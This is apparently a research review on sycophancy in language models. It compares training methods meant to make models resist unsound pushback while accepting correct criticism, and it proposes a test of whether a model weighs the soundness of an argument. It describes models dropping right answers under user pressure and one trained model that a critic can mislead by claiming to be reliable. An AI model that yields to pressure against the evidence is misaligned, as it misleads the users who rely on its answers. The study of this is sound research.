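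*BASIL* (2025) points out that sycophancy can hide stubbornness. If a model reacts too weakly to evidence, pressure from a user can push it closer to the correct probability by accident. A test of how a model uses criticism should therefore also include evidence presented without social pressure.

### Training on both kinds of case

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their models on debates. In half, the other side tried to talk the model out of a right answer, and in the other half it offered a right answer to replace a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the model handled correctly.

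| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, keeps right answer | Llama-3.1-8B, accepts right answer | Llama-3.1-70B, keeps right answer | Llama-3.1-70B, accepts right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Only balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance, and it did so for both Llama models. With Mistral-7B, it raised resistance from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered acceptance from 65.6% to 59.2%.

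Later attempts have had mixed results. When Ma and colleagues trained models both to resist pressure and to use evidence, the two abilities failed to improve together in 7 of 16 combinations. Three of the seven involved Qwen3-8B, which had been the least likely to yield before training. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides the GRPO reward into five terms, including separate terms for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the evidence provided. This reduced sycophancy in five base models, by up to 17 points on a type of prompt not in the training data.

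Abbasloo and Cheng have the model answer a question, argue against that answer in a separate context without seeing the answer key, then judge the argument and give a final answer. The model is rewarded for a right first answer, for judging the argument correctly and for a right final answer. It loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or rejecting a correct challenge. They then test the models on 327 questions with 17 challengers.

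| Model | Keeps right answer against wrong challenge, before and after training | Accepts correct challenge to wrong answer, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3%, 88.9% | 84.1%, 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1%, 89.5% | 93.2%, 55.4% |

Overall accuracy after a challenge rose by 12.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.4 for Gemma-2 9B. But the improvements were unequal despite equal penalties, and the models became much worse at accepting correct challenges. If the two kinds of case in the table were equally common, Qwen3-8B's average would rise only from 68.7% to 71.1%, and Gemma's from 59.2% to 72.5%. So most of Qwen's gain probably depends on the mix of cases in the test.

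The share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B kept after a correct challenge rose from about 16% to 47%. So although the method reduced sycophancy, it would leave a training pipeline with about three times as many of these persistent errors. Abbasloo and Cheng checked whether the models had merely become less willing to switch. They biased the untrained Gemma towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. The untrained model was still 7.5 points less accurate with one outside challenger and 4.4 points less accurate with another, so training had also improved Gemma's choice of which answers to keep.

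### Whether a balanced set is enough

The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama are the best evidence for the view that a balanced set solves the problem. The model improved at both tasks, even though nobody labelled which arguments were sound. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at how the balanced 8-billion-parameter model decided when to switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision 96% of the time. In effect, it had learned to pick whichever answer it found more plausible.

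That works well if the model judges plausibility accurately, and it protects the model from a persuasive critic with an absurd answer, but it works poorly if the model rates its own wrong answer as far more plausible than the right one. Many persistent errors are probably like this, since they were most common where a model kept giving the same answer. To correct them, a model has to let a sound argument override its initial judgment.

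*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) holds that a change of answer is justified by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that standard, an answer key is an imperfect guide to good behaviour because it rewards a model for adopting a user's lucky guess and penalizes it for following credible but misleading evidence.

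Their tests of frontier models also show why a low sycophancy score can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between the two sources, by 6 points rather than 20. When Shapira and colleagues added prompts warning models against agreeing with the user, the models also followed reliable sources less often.

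A second experiment by the *Resist and Update* team shows how a mixture of training examples can fail. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of resisting bare pressure and examples of following testimony, and varied the weight on the testimony examples. They then tested the model with a reliable source and with one that was right only half the time and so carried no information. The table gives the percentage of cases handled correctly.

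| Weight on following testimony | Follows reliable source | Rejects uninformative source | Resists bare pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 52% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |

Training did not teach the model to follow one source and reject the other, whatever weight was used. The training labels depended on whether a message looked like testimony, so the model was not rewarded for considering how reliable the source was. It also lost some of its earlier ability to follow the right source.

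Yang and Yeung then made the correct action depend on the source's reliability. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, and a source that is right with probability r gives the opposite answer, then by Bayes' rule the model should switch only if r > p. With r = 0.75, for example, it should switch at p = 0.7 and keep its answer at p = 0.8. Direct preference optimization on a balanced set of such cases raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. Fine-tuning on the correct replies alone gave 50%.

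This supports the case for a balanced set, provided the set varies the feature that should determine whether the model accepts a criticism. But the model learned to go by what the source said about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A bad critic could therefore mislead this model by claiming to be right 95% of the time.

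A model also needs enough tokens to examine a criticism. Lee asked Qwen3-4B "Are you sure?" after each answer. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, so most of the additional changes were corrections. Some of the apparent conflict between resisting bad criticism and accepting good criticism may therefore come from tests that cut the model's reasoning short. Lee tested only small models, with a challenge that gave no reasons.

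### A test of whether the model judges the criticism

A balanced test can't separate the two views, because its right answers usually come with sound arguments and its wrong answers with unsound ones. A model that compares only the answers can score as well as one that follows the arguments.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, offer a measurement that comes closer. They had models play students with a particular misconception and gave each one three kinds of feedback: a correction of that misconception, a correction of a different one, and a bare statement that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates at which the model then switches to the right answer, the selective flip score is

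F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2.

A score near 0 means the content of the feedback made little difference. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, switched 91%, 89% and 73% of the time on arithmetic problems, for a score of 0.10. Training raised scores by as much as 0.555. However, a high score shouldn't be the goal when a model is solving a problem, because the model ought to find its mistake even after a vague hint.

A developer could adapt the idea to persistent errors by starting with questions on which the model prefers its wrong answer even with the right one beside it. The developer would then give the model one of two criticisms that propose the same right answer in the same tone and length. One makes a sound argument, and the other makes an argument with a flaw in its main step. If the model accepts the sound criticism 60% of the time and the flawed one 58%, it is responding to the proposed answer or to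 the fact of being criticized. If it accepts the flawed one only 20% of the time, its response depends on whether the argument is sound.

Such questions would be hard for the model because it can't rely on already knowing the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured a similar difficulty by asking Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a smaller model's successful and failed revisions. Gemini picked the successful one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with feedback. So a model can often recognize a good correction that it couldn't have made without feedback, though less reliably.
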